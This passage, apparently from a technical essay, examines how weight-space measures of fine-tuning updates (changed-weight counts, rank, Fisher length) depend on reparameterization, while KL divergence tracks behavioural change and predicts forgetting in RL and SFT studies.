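y = Σⱼ dⱼ · SiLU(gⱼ·x) · (uⱼ·x).

The sum runs over the layer's hidden units. Unit j's weights are row j of the gate projection (gⱼ), row j of the up-projection (uⱼ) and column j of the down-projection (dⱼ). SiLU is a fixed curved function.

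The order of the terms in a sum doesn't affect the result, so we can reorder the hidden units as long as each unit keeps its own three lists of weights. In a model of width 4,096, each unit has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, so swapping two units can change 24,576 stored weights without changing any output.

We can also multiply uⱼ by a number c and divide dⱼ by c without changing the network's output, because the two factors cancel. The gate row has to stay as it is, since SiLU(cz) is not c × SiLU(z). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses this scaling and similar ones in attention. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) notes that c can be −1 for this kind of layer, which reverses the signs of both uⱼ and dⱼ.

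The third rewriting applies to attention, where each layer has several heads working in parallel. A head's value matrix V turns each token's vector xₜ into a shorter vector, often of 128 numbers. The head averages these short vectors with weights pₜ, and its output matrix O turns the average back into a full-length vector:

O × Σₜ pₜVxₜ.

Let R be a 128 × 128 rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. If we replace V by RV and O by ORᵀ, the head computes

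ORᵀ × Σₜ pₜRVxₜ = O(RᵀR) × Σₜ pₜVxₜ = O × Σₜ pₜVxₜ.

The output matrix undoes the rotation, so the rest of the network receives the same vector as before. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows that any invertible matrix can replace the rotation if O is multiplied by that matrix's inverse. The head's behaviour therefore depends on V and O only through their product. In many recent models, several heads share one value matrix, so their output matrices must all undo the same rotation.

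Other rewritings are possible only when the weights have particular values. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a hidden unit that is never active on the inputs the network receives. Its outgoing weights can take any values, so an update that changed all of them would have no effect on the network's output.

### One changed weight that becomes 128

Suppose fine-tuning changed a single entry of one head's value matrix, by an amount δ in row i and column j. We now rotate this head in both the base model and the tuned model, with the same R. The update to the value matrix was Δ, and it becomes

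R(V + Δ) − RV = RΔ.

The only non-zero column of RΔ is column j, which equals δ times column i of R. Some rotations of this size have entries that are all ±1/√128, or about ±0.088. If R is one of them, all 128 entries in column j change, each by about ±0.088δ. The update to the output matrix is still zero.

Both models compute what they did before, so their behaviour differs in the same way, but the number of changed weights has risen from 1 to 128. Reversing the rewrite reduces the number from 128 to 1.

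The effect is larger for a realistic update. A randomly chosen rotation R almost certainly makes every entry in a column of RΔ non-zero if the same column of Δ contains even one change. If training changed 20% of a head's value weights in scattered positions, practically every column contains a change, and the matrix's update sparsity falls from 80% to zero. If training changed only 1%, about 72% of the columns contain a change, and sparsity falls from 99% to 28%.

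### Which measures survive which rewriting

The table covers the measures discussed so far and two that describe the outputs: KL divergence and Fisher-weighted length, √(ΔᵀFΔ), where F is the Fisher matrix. The three middle columns assume exact arithmetic and the same rewriting of both models. In the last column, we rewrite only the tuned model.

| Measure | Permute hidden units | Scale by c and 1/c | Rotate a head | Rewrite only the tuned model |
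|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed-weight count | same | same, unless the tolerance is fixed | changes | changes |
| Rank | same | same | same | changes |
| Effective rank | same | changes | same | changes |
| Frobenius norm | same | changes | same | changes |
| Fisher-weighted length, full matrix | same | same | same | changes |
| Fisher-weighted length, diagonal only | same | same | changes | changes |
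| KL divergence | same | same | same | same |

The entries for the three joint rewritings follow from what each one does to Δ:

- **Changed-weight count.** A permutation only moves the entries of Δ, and scaling cannot turn a zero into a non-zero number, but a rotation mixes zeros with non-zeros. With a fixed tolerance such as 10⁻⁵, scaling matters too, because doubling a row can lift a change of 0.000008 above the threshold.
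- **Rank.** All three rewritings multiply the update to each matrix by an invertible matrix, which never alters rank.
- **Effective rank.** Permutations and rotations keep every singular value. Scaling one row by a large c can make that row dominate the matrix and bring the effective rank down to 1.
- **Frobenius norm.** This is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A permutation reorders the squares and a rotation preserves their sum (128 × δ²/128 = δ² in the example), but scaling changes them.
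- **Fisher-weighted length with the full matrix.** Each rewriting multiplies the list of weights by some matrix A, so Δ becomes AΔ. The Fisher matrix becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀFA⁻¹, and the factors of A cancel in ΔᵀFΔ.
- **Fisher-weighted length with only the diagonal.** Researchers often keep only the diagonal of F because the full matrix is far too large to store. Under scaling, an entry of Δ grows by c and its diagonal entry in F shrinks by c², so they still cancel. A rotation moves part of F off the diagonal, where this version ignores it.
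- **KL divergence.** It depends only on the models' outputs, which none of the rewritings affect.

Rewriting only the tuned model is the hardest case. If the tuned model is a copy of the base model with two hidden units swapped, the KL divergence between them is zero, but up to 24,576 weights differ. In the up-projection, the difference has rank 1 instead of 0, and its Frobenius norm can be large. Even the full Fisher-weighted length is normally above zero, because it approximates the effect of small changes and a swap is not small.

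Developers do apply such rewritings to finished models. Kim describes software that rescales paired weight matrices to reduce the error from storing them in fewer bits, and software that rotates a model's internal vectors before deleting some rows and columns of its weight matrices. If a developer released a tuned model after such a rewriting, subtracting the base weights could show changes almost everywhere, regardless of how many weights the fine-tuning had changed.

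Separate training runs can also end far apart in weight space while behaving alike. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds to classify elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation. Every pair of models agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves. But when Konda moved the weights in a straight line from one model to another, accuracy fell to an average low of about 44%. Konda did not first permute or rescale the weights to align the models, so the experiment does not show how much of the distance is due to such rewritings.

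### Storing the rewritten model in bf16

These equalities are only approximate on a computer. Permuting hidden units moves stored values without altering them, so the only possible error comes from adding the terms in a different order. Scaling by a power of two changes only the exponent in bf16, so it adds no rounding error unless the numbers are extremely large or small. Rotation produces numbers that bf16 usually cannot represent exactly, and rounding can change each one by up to about 0.4%.

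The error from that rounding can be larger than the update. Suppose the changed weight in the example was near 0.02 and moved by one bf16 spacing, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. After the rotation, 128 entries each move by about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 9% of a spacing if those weights are also near 0.02. Most of them round to the same bf16 number in both models, but about 11 are close enough to the midpoint between two bf16 numbers to round differently, and each of those changes by a whole spacing. The count is then about 11 instead of 128, and the stored update is more than three times as large in Frobenius norm as the original. To compare rotated models, we should therefore subtract them in 32 bits before rounding to bf16.

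The outputs also need checking, because small rounding errors in many weights could add up. Kim compares the models' predictions before measuring anything else. The largest disagreement in tests of language models came from rescaling one layer of GPT-2-large, which changed the most probable next token in 0.05% of cases.

### The same objection to flat minima

The objection became well known through a debate about why neural networks generalize to data they were not trained on. Some researchers had proposed that networks generalize better when training ends near a flat minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu et al., 2017) showed that most definitions of flatness give different results when the same network is written with different weights.

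Their argument uses networks with the ReLU function, max(0, z), which satisfies max(0, αz) = α × max(0, z) for any positive α. We can therefore multiply the weights before a ReLU layer by α and divide those after it by α. Take a network with two weights that outputs b × max(0, ax), and train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1. For positive a and b, the loss is (ab − 1)², and every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. The curvature in the steepest direction there is

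2(a² + b²).

With a = b = 1 the sharpness is 4, and with a = 0.1 and b = 10 it is about 200. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they must generalize equally well, but the second minimum is about 50 times sharper.

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent one whose curvature is as large as we like. Another definition of flatness, the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum of these networks, so it cannot distinguish good minima from bad. They could not find a similar problem for a definition that tests sharpness only within a random subset of directions, as long as the form of the network stays fixed.

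They trace the problem to earlier arguments for flatness that relied on KL divergence. Those arguments did not carry over to flatness because flatness, unlike KL divergence, depends on how the weights are written. Inferring a small change in behaviour from a sparse update has a similar flaw, since sparsity also depends on how the weights are written and behaviour does not.

Later researchers tried to correct the flatness measure by multiplying each layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, point out that this cancels the effect of rescaling a whole layer but not of rescaling single neurons. A measure that is unaffected by one way of rewriting the network can still change under another. For example, the diagonal version of the Fisher-weighted length stays the same under scaling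 but changes under rotation.

### Data-free metrics

A recent form of the objection concerns metrics meant to judge a trained network from its weights alone. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) examined a family of such metrics based on the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of the weight matrix W. The best known, α, comes from fitting a power law to these eigenvalues. Its proponents say that well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6.

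The scaling argument of Dinh and colleagues rules out several of these metrics. Multiplying one matrix by b and dividing the next by b multiplies the eigenvalues by b² and 1/b² respectively, so metrics such as the largest eigenvalue can take any positive value. But α describes only the shape of the distribution, so scaling doesn't change it.

To test α, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks' average accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8. The researchers then replaced one layer at a time, either with its values from before training or with new random numbers.

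| Change to one of the three later 512 × 512 layers | Effect on accuracy | Effect on α |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to values before training | fell by 1.4 to 1.9 points | often far outside 2–6 |
| Fill with new random numbers | fell to about chance | also scattered widely, with some networks still near 5 |

A network could therefore perform well with a bad α or be useless with a good one. The researchers also randomized single layers of two image models and two versions of GPT-2, with ten random draws per layer, and found almost no correlation between α and performance. When they trained networks with α held at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, all three groups reached similar accuracy. They suggest that trained networks usually fall in the "good" range partly because developers initialize them in similar ways.

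The paper calls these replacements functionally preserving, but they are not exact reparameterizations. After one of those three layers was reset, the network still gave the same answer for about 96% of test images, but its KL divergence from the original was about 0.3. The divergence would also be 0.3 if the original network were certain of an answer and the changed network gave that answer a probability of 74%. The experiment shows that α is a poor predictor of accuracy, but not that α can vary while the function stays fixed. It also examines whole weight matrices rather than fine-tuning updates.

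Each reset layer has 262,144 weights, and resetting it undoes everything training did to them. That is a dense update to the layer when measured by the number of weights changed, but it left most of the network's answers unchanged.

Kim's tests with exact rescalings show that the choice of coordinates can have practical consequences. Some developers shrink a model by deleting the attention heads with the smallest gradients. But rescaling a head's matrices changes its gradients, and Kim proves that suitable rescalings can rank the heads in any order by gradient size. In the most extreme of 14 tests, deleting 22 heads by this rule from each of two versions of a text classifier left one with 94.8% accuracy and the other with 50.9%. The two versions had made identical predictions before the deletions, and the sets of deleted heads differed in only four.

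### Rewriting a model before training it

So far, we have rewritten both models only after fine-tuning was finished, which could change only the description of the update. If we instead rewrite the base model before fine-tuning it, the optimizer works on the rewritten weights and may arrive at a different function.

Whether rewriting a network changes the function it learns in fine-tuning depends on the optimizer. Permuting the hidden units makes no difference with either SGD or Adam, because each weight keeps its gradient history. A rotation makes no difference with SGD, because the gradient rotates with the weights. It can make a difference with Adam, because Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which does not commute with rotation.

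Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Adam's first step moves both by the learning rate η. If we rotate the two weights by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 0.64 and 0.78, and Adam again moves both by η. But when we rotate this step back to compare it with the original, the first weight has moved by 1.41η and the second has not moved. After one step, the two runs no longer compute the same function.

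Scaling affects both optimizers. If we multiply an up-projection row by c, its gradient is divided by c. In the original units, SGD's step for that row becomes c² times smaller and Adam's about c times smaller. Kim also found that AdamW's updates still depended on the scaling after its stored averages were correctly converted to the new weights.

In *The Path Not Taken*, researchers rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, before RL. In layer 20 they rotated the value and output matrices and shuffled the attention heads, and in layer 25 they applied only the rotation. They measured what share of the weights that changed in an ordinary run also changed in the rewritten model. As a control, they compared the ordinary run with another run from the unmodified model.

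The overlap fell to about chance in the two altered layers (below chance, according to an appendix) and stayed high in all the others. The researchers interpret this as causal evidence for their three-stage theory, in which the structure of the pretrained model steers RL's updates.

The experiment with shuffled heads is weak evidence for that. If RL changes the same weights after the heads have moved, the changes appear in new positions, so overlap falls even though the learning is the same. The researchers do not mention moving the heads back before comparing positions.

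Layer 25 is more informative because relabelling individual weights cannot undo a rotation. But the rotation mixes up to 128 original weights into each new one. This changes which positions hold small weights, which could by itself lower the overlap. The rotation mixes the dimensions within a head, so it would also blur the stripes of changed weights that the paper found in attention matrices if those stripes follow single dimensions.

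A better test would rotate the 32-bit update from the altered model back into the original coordinates and compare it with the update from an ordinary run. If the two were similar, RL would have changed the function in much the same way from both starting points, and only the coordinates used to describe that change would differ.

The ordinary and rewritten runs might change nearly the same number of weights. Rotating roughly normally distributed weights gives weights with a similar spread of sizes, and Adam takes steps of similar size in both runs, so a similar share of weights should cross the rounding threshold. But rotating the models only after training could take update sparsity from 80% to zero. High sparsity after RL is therefore probably common to many ways of writing the base model, but only when we count changes in the coordinates that the optimizer used.

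### Why the coordinates used in training still matter

One might object that these rewritings are artificial, because developers train a model in one particular set of coordinates. Adam and bf16 act on the parameters as written in those coordinates, so a count in randomly rotated coordinates describes a training process that never took place. Some evidence supports this objection. Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that when they rescaled a network to make its minimum look sharper or flatter, further training soon brought the flatness back to a typical value, so the coordinates that training produces are not arbitrary.

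The network's original coordinates are the right ones for questions about training and storage. The number of changed bf16 values determines how much data PULSE sends between machines, so a rotation that made the update dense would make the transfer larger. The positions of the changes can also give information about the optimizer, the number format or the sizes of the pretrained weights.

Rotation raises the count from 1 to 128 but leaves the difference in behaviour between the two models exactly the same, so the count does not measure that difference.

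The count could still be a useful proxy if it closely tracked behaviour for models trained in the usual coordinates. *Do We Need Adam?* gives some evidence that it doesn't, because AdamW and SGD produced similar mathematics scores despite very different counts. Anyone relying on the proxy would have to calibrate it against the models' outputs for each combination of base model, optimizer and number format.

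## Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Researchers measure how far fine-tuning has moved a language model's behaviour by running the base and tuned models on the same text and comparing the probabilities they give to each possible next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which stays the same if either model's weights are rewritten without changing its outputs. It measures how large a change in behaviour is, but not how simple it is.

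### Forward and reverse KL

Write π₀ for the base model's output distribution and π for the tuned model's. The forward KL is

KL(π₀ || π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It averages over what the base model would write, and asks how much less likely the tuned model makes it. The reverse KL, KL(π || π₀), swaps the two models and averages over what the tuned model would write. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A forward KL of 1 nat means that the base model's outputs have become about 2.7 times less likely, as a geometric average.

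For example, suppose the answer to a question is twelve, and fine-tuning has encouraged the model to write numbers as digits. The base model chooses between three next tokens:

| Next token | Base | Tuned | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.243 | 0.365 |
| "twelve" | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.361 | −0.108 |
| "about" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.348 | 0.234 |

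The two directions can differ much more than this. Forward KL is mainly sensitive to behaviour that the model has lost. If the base model gives two answers equally often and the tuned model gives one of them 99.9% of the time, the forward KL is 2.76 nats and the reverse KL is 0.69. Reverse KL is mainly sensitive to behaviour that the model has gained. If 1% of the tuned model's responses are something the base model would write with a probability of only e⁻⁵⁰, the reverse KL is 0.44 nats and the forward KL is 0.01.

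The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are not standard. *The Path Not Taken* calls KL(π || π₀) the forward KL, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

### Estimating KL from sampled text

A language model can write far too many responses for anyone to add up the sum directly. But the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the KL for a prompt x splits into one term per token:

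KL(π₀ || π) = E[ Σₜ KL(π₀(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) || π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)) ].

The average E is over responses y from the base model. To estimate it, researchers follow these steps:

1. Sample responses to the prompt from the base model.
2. Run both models over those responses and record their next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Compute the KL at each position, as in the table above, and add up the results.
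4. Average over responses and prompts.

For the reverse KL, the responses come from the tuned model. Step 3 takes less computation if it uses only the sampled token and records the logarithm of the ratio between that token's probabilities under the two models. This estimate is correct on average but noisier, and its value for a single response can be negative even though the true KL never is.

Some researchers report the total shift over a response, and others report the average per token. A shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

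Shortcuts in computing KL can also narrow what it measures. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) computes KL only for the first token of the response, and only over the ten tokens that the tuned model ranks highest. If both models start with "The" and then give different answers, this measure would be close to zero.

### The choice of prompts

A figure for the whole model needs one more average, over prompts:

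D = E[ KL(π₀(· | x) || π(· | x)) ], with x drawn from a chosen distribution of prompts.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer legal questions in French and changes nothing else. The KL will be large on legal questions and close to zero on requests for recipes. Both figures are correct, and no neutral set of prompts would give the model's one true distance from its base. *LLM DNA* (2025) measures distances between language models to trace which was derived from which. Evaluating every possible input is infeasible, so it averages over prompts drawn from a stated distribution.

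An average can also hide a large change that affects few prompts. Suppose a tuned model behaves exactly like its base except when the prompt contains a particular phrase, which happens in one prompt in 100,000. On those prompts the KL is 10 nats, so the base model's usual responses have become about 22,000 times less likely. The average over all prompts is

10 / 100,000 = 0.0001 nats.

A tiny shift of 0.0001 nats on every prompt would give the same average.

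In practice the estimate would probably be exactly zero, because a sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including the phrase. A sample would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it. *LLM DNA* proves that its sampled distance is close to the true one, but only by assuming that the distance on any single prompt has an upper limit. KL has no upper limit, so a small sample can miss most of it. Reporting the largest values as well as the mean would help, as would testing different kinds of prompt separately, but neither can reveal a behaviour that no tested prompt triggers.

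### From a weight change to KL

For small updates, the Fisher matrix F links the weights to KL:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F has one row and one column for each weight:

F = E[ ∇log π₀(y | x) × ∇log π₀(y | x)ᵀ ].

The gradient ∇log π₀(y | x) gives the rate at which the log-probability of a response changes with each weight, and the average is over prompts and the base model's responses to them. F therefore depends on the choice of prompts, as KL does. The formula has no term linear in Δ because KL is zero at Δ = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero. Forward and reverse KL are equal to this order of approximation.

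Take a model with only two weights and

F = diag(10000, 0.01),

meaning that the two diagonal entries are 10,000 and 0.01 and the others are zero. Then:

- A step of 0.01 along the first axis gives a KL of ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5.
- A step of 1 along the second axis gives a KL of ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005.

The step along the second axis is 100 times longer than the step along the first, but it moves the model's behaviour only a hundredth as far. Each step changes exactly one weight, so counting changed weights does not distinguish them.

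The same formula gives the bound in *The Path Not Taken*, ||Δ|| ≤ √(2K/μ), where K is the KL limit for one step and μ is the smallest curvature, or sensitivity, in the directions of the update. The bound therefore depends on the flattest of those directions. In the example, a KL limit of 0.005 gives a bound of √(0.01/0.01) = 1, which is correct for a step along the second axis but 1,000 times too loose along the first, where the same limit allows a step of only 0.001. If the smallest curvature were 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.01, the bound would be 1,000, far larger than any movement that occurs in training, and a curvature of zero would give no bound.

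Transformers have directions with zero curvature, because gradually rotating an attention head's value and output matrices together moves the weights without changing the outputs. The proof excludes such directions by assuming that μ is positive for the directions in the update. But the researchers do not measure μ, because computing the curvature of a model that writes long responses takes too much compute. The bound therefore shows that a small KL can limit how far the weights move, but not by how much in a real model.

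The bound also runs in the wrong direction for anyone who wants to infer a small change in behaviour from a small change in the weights. That inference depends on the largest curvature, λ:

KL ≤ ½ λ ||Δ||², approximately.

With λ = 10,000, a step of 0.01 can already produce a KL of 0.5.

A limit on each step is also much weaker than a limit on a whole run. If F stayed constant and 300 equal steps pointed in the same direction, the update would be 300 times as long as one step and the KL 90,000 times as large, so a KL of 10⁻⁶ per step would grow to 0.09. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, the KL would grow to only about 0.0003.

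### Weight distance and output distance during training

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, provided early evidence that, in ordinary training, the distance between the weights of two versions of a network can be a poor guide to the distance between their outputs. They trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, and saved it repeatedly. For each pair of saved versions, they measured both distances, using the root mean square difference between the two versions' predicted probabilities over a set of images as the output distance.

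How the distances were related depended on which versions they compared:

- **From the starting point.** Networks whose weights had moved further also had outputs that had moved further, but the relationship changed during training.
- **Between successive epochs** (passes through the training data). For most of training, the correlation was negative, so epochs in which the weights moved further tended to change the outputs less.
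- **Between successive steps.** The distances were correlated late in training but less so early on, when the network was learning fastest.

A given movement of the weights generally changed the outputs more at the start of training than at the end. The ratio between output distance and weight distance stabilised at about the time test accuracy stopped improving, although both the outputs and the weights kept changing.

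Benjamin and colleagues also trained three networks from different random weights. The networks started far apart in weight space and moved further apart. Their outputs, however, were nearly the same at the start, followed almost the same path early in training, and diverged only later.

The evidence comes from small image classifiers trained from scratch, so the ratios may not apply to fine-tuned language models. The relationship also shifted when the researchers removed batch normalization and weight decay, two common training techniques. This strengthens their main point, because the ratio between weight distance and output distance would have to be measured again for each setting.

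### Approximating the distance between two functions

Weighting parameter changes by the Fisher matrix should give a better estimate of behavioural change than plain weight distance, but the formula assumes a small update. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, found that even the exact second-order version can perform poorly when used to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks.

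The toy network that outputs a × b × x shows what can go wrong. Changing its weights from a = 2 and b = 3 to a = 6 and b = 1 leaves the output at 6x. But the second-order formula treats the output as a linear function of the weights, and so predicts a change of

(3 × 4 + 2 × (−2)) × x = 8x.

It leaves out the interaction between the two changes, 4 × (−2) × x = −8x, which cancels the predicted change exactly.

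Dhawan and colleagues developed an approximation that keeps such interactions. It linearizes only the network's activation functions and leaves the products of weights in different layers unchanged, so it is exact for a network like a × b × x. In their tests, its estimates correlated better with the true output distance than those of the fully linear approximation, and the advantage grew with the number of layers.

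The new method's practical benefit varied between tests. When a network learned pairs of handwritten digits one after another, one version of the new method reached an average accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 63.1% for an established method that uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. But much of this gap may arise because the established method ignores the rest of the matrix. On a harder image task, where the new approximation and the fully linear one could both use stored examples, the new one reached 78.3% and the linear one 77.6%.

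These approximations are useful mainly when the original data is unavailable or too large to process repeatedly. Anyone with both language models and a set of prompts can measure KL directly, without assuming that the update is small.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) compares distributions over networks instead of two single networks. It converts distributions over weights into distributions over outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The KL divergence between the output distributions cannot exceed the KL divergence between the weight distributions, because the conversion discards weight differences that don't affect those outputs.

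### Which measure predicts forgetting

A good measure of how far behaviour has moved should help predict side effects such as forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities). Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing RL and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for drifting from the base model. They measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following.

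Researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new task and retaining old ones. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on the old ones hardly changed. SFT could reach similar performance on the new task, but only with much more forgetting.

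Searching systematically for the cause in large models would have taken too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network on two tasks at once, using 500 images for each. In FashionMNIST, the network names items of clothing. In ParityMNIST, it sees a handwritten digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on FashionMNIST.

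Several labels are correct, so a network can solve the task perfectly in many ways. RL rewarded any correct label. One form of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and another used two labels for each parity. Training with 15 learning rates and saving checkpoints along the way produced about 500 trained networks per method.

For each measure, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

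| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
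| Sparsity of the update | no score |
| Rank of the update | no score |

The output measures in the table use ParityMNIST images, so KL on the new task predicted losses on a different task. Because RL and SFT fell on the same curve, the training method adds little to the prediction once we know the KL.

All of these figures come from the toy task. For the language models, a quadratic fit of forgetting to forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates. They give no R² for the weight measures in language models, so we do not know whether KL's advantage over weight distance is as large there.

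The table does not show that sparsity and rank are poor predictors of forgetting, because it gives no score for either. The scores are probably missing because both quantities hardly varied, so they could not be correlated with forgetting. In 32-bit training the updates were not sparse, and every algorithm produced updates of full rank.

The 0.58 for Fisher-weighted change is surprising, because the Fisher formula should approximate KL. One difference is that the researchers computed the Fisher matrix on old-task inputs, but that should have helped, since KL on the old task would measure forgetting almost directly. The low score suggests that many of the updates were too large for the approximation to hold, although using a simplified Fisher matrix could also explain it.

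### Testing whether KL causes forgetting

A correlation alone cannot show that a smaller KL reduces forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also controlled the KL. On the toy task, they could calculate the perfect solution closest to the base network. For each image, this solution sets the base network's probabilities for incorrect labels to zero and scales up the rest to total 1. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network forgot about as much as RL. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the behaviour that training aims for, not on whether training uses RL or SFT.

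The same calculation helps to explain why RL moves less. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. Among all the distributions that solve it every time, the closest to the base model in reverse KL is the base model's own distribution restricted to correct responses, and its distance is

KL = −log p.

If a model already solves a problem 25% of the time, its behaviour needs to move only 1.39 nats to solve it every time, and if it solves the problem 95% of the time, 0.05 nats is enough. Demonstrations from another source can be much further from the model's current behaviour, even if they are no more correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL finds the closest solution under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

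Their experiments support the broader idea that learning from the model's own samples keeps KL small. On the chemistry questions, an algorithm that only imitated correct answers sampled from the current model behaved like ordinary RL. SimPO, which also learns from incorrect answers but takes all its examples from a fixed set, behaved like SFT.

### A weaker relation in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less than SFT and that the use of the model's own samples is the main reason. But they found a less regular relation between forward KL and forgetting. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and measured the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training. "SFT" used answers from a larger model, and "Self-SFT" used correct answers that the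 starting model had written before training. For two small models, they estimated forward KL from 100 examples per task:

| Model | Method | IFEval: drop / KL | MMLU: drop / KL | Countdown: drop / KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Self-SFT | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
| Llama 1B | SFT | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1254.7 |
| Llama 1B | GRPO | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
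| Qwen 1.5B | Self-SFT | 3.0 / 25.0 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 19.5 / 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT | 6.2 / 47.8 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 29.5 / 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement. Across all 18 results, the Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. This is not on the same scale as the R² values of Shenfeld and colleagues. A straight-line fit to these results has an R² of 0.27, the square of the correlation.

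The correlation is low partly because the three tasks have very different KL values. The Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and forgot nothing, while the one trained with SFT on IFEval had a lower KL of 61.1 and lost 26.2 points. When calculated separately for each task, the correlation rises to 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. KL values measured on different sets of prompts are therefore hard to compare, even when the models and training methods are the same.

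These higher correlations come mostly from the gap between GRPO, an RL method, and the two forms of SFT. In these experiments, GRPO always had the lowest forward KL and the least forgetting. Between SFT and Self-SFT, the model with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons, so forward KL did not reliably predict which of the two would forget more.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found a mixed relation between KL and forgetting, in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights that had learned new facts. On one dataset, a higher KL correlated moderately with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction following. On another, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative for instruction following. With only six results for each model and task, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically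 significant at the 5% level, so these results cast doubt on a general law but don't refute it.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports a link between KL from the base model and loss of helpfulness and safety, but only for fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. Across a wide range of training settings, scores for both fell as KL grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently at around 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less at a given KL.

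Researchers have also begun to look for causes of forgetting inside the model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) starts from the view that KL does not fully predict forgetting, and measures how much fine-tuning damages circuits, which are groups of attention heads that work together on a task. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, SFT learned faster than RL but disrupted more of the circuits. Results from one model and one task are not enough to tell whether circuit damage predicts forgetting better than KL does.

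### Scores, disagreements and activations

KL is not the only way to compare two models' behaviour, and other measures can be more useful for some purposes.

**Task scores** are the easiest to interpret, but they combine many answers into one number. Two models that each solve 70% of a test could get different results on as many as 60% of the problems. Scores also leave out changes the test does not grade, such as tone or length. KL, however, does not measure whether a change is an improvement.

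**Disagreement rates** count how often two models give different answers or rank different tokens first. In the example with "12" and "twelve", both models rank "12" first, so the disagreement is zero even though the forward KL is 0.348. Conversely, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 and fine-tuning swaps them, the top token changes but the KL is only 0.000008. If the model always outputs the most likely token, that swap could change the rest of the response.

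KL and token disagreement would both count a switch from "twelve" to "a dozen" as a change, because neither accounts for meaning. *LLM DNA* partly avoids this problem by comparing numerical representations of what the responses mean, but its result depends on how well those representations capture meaning.
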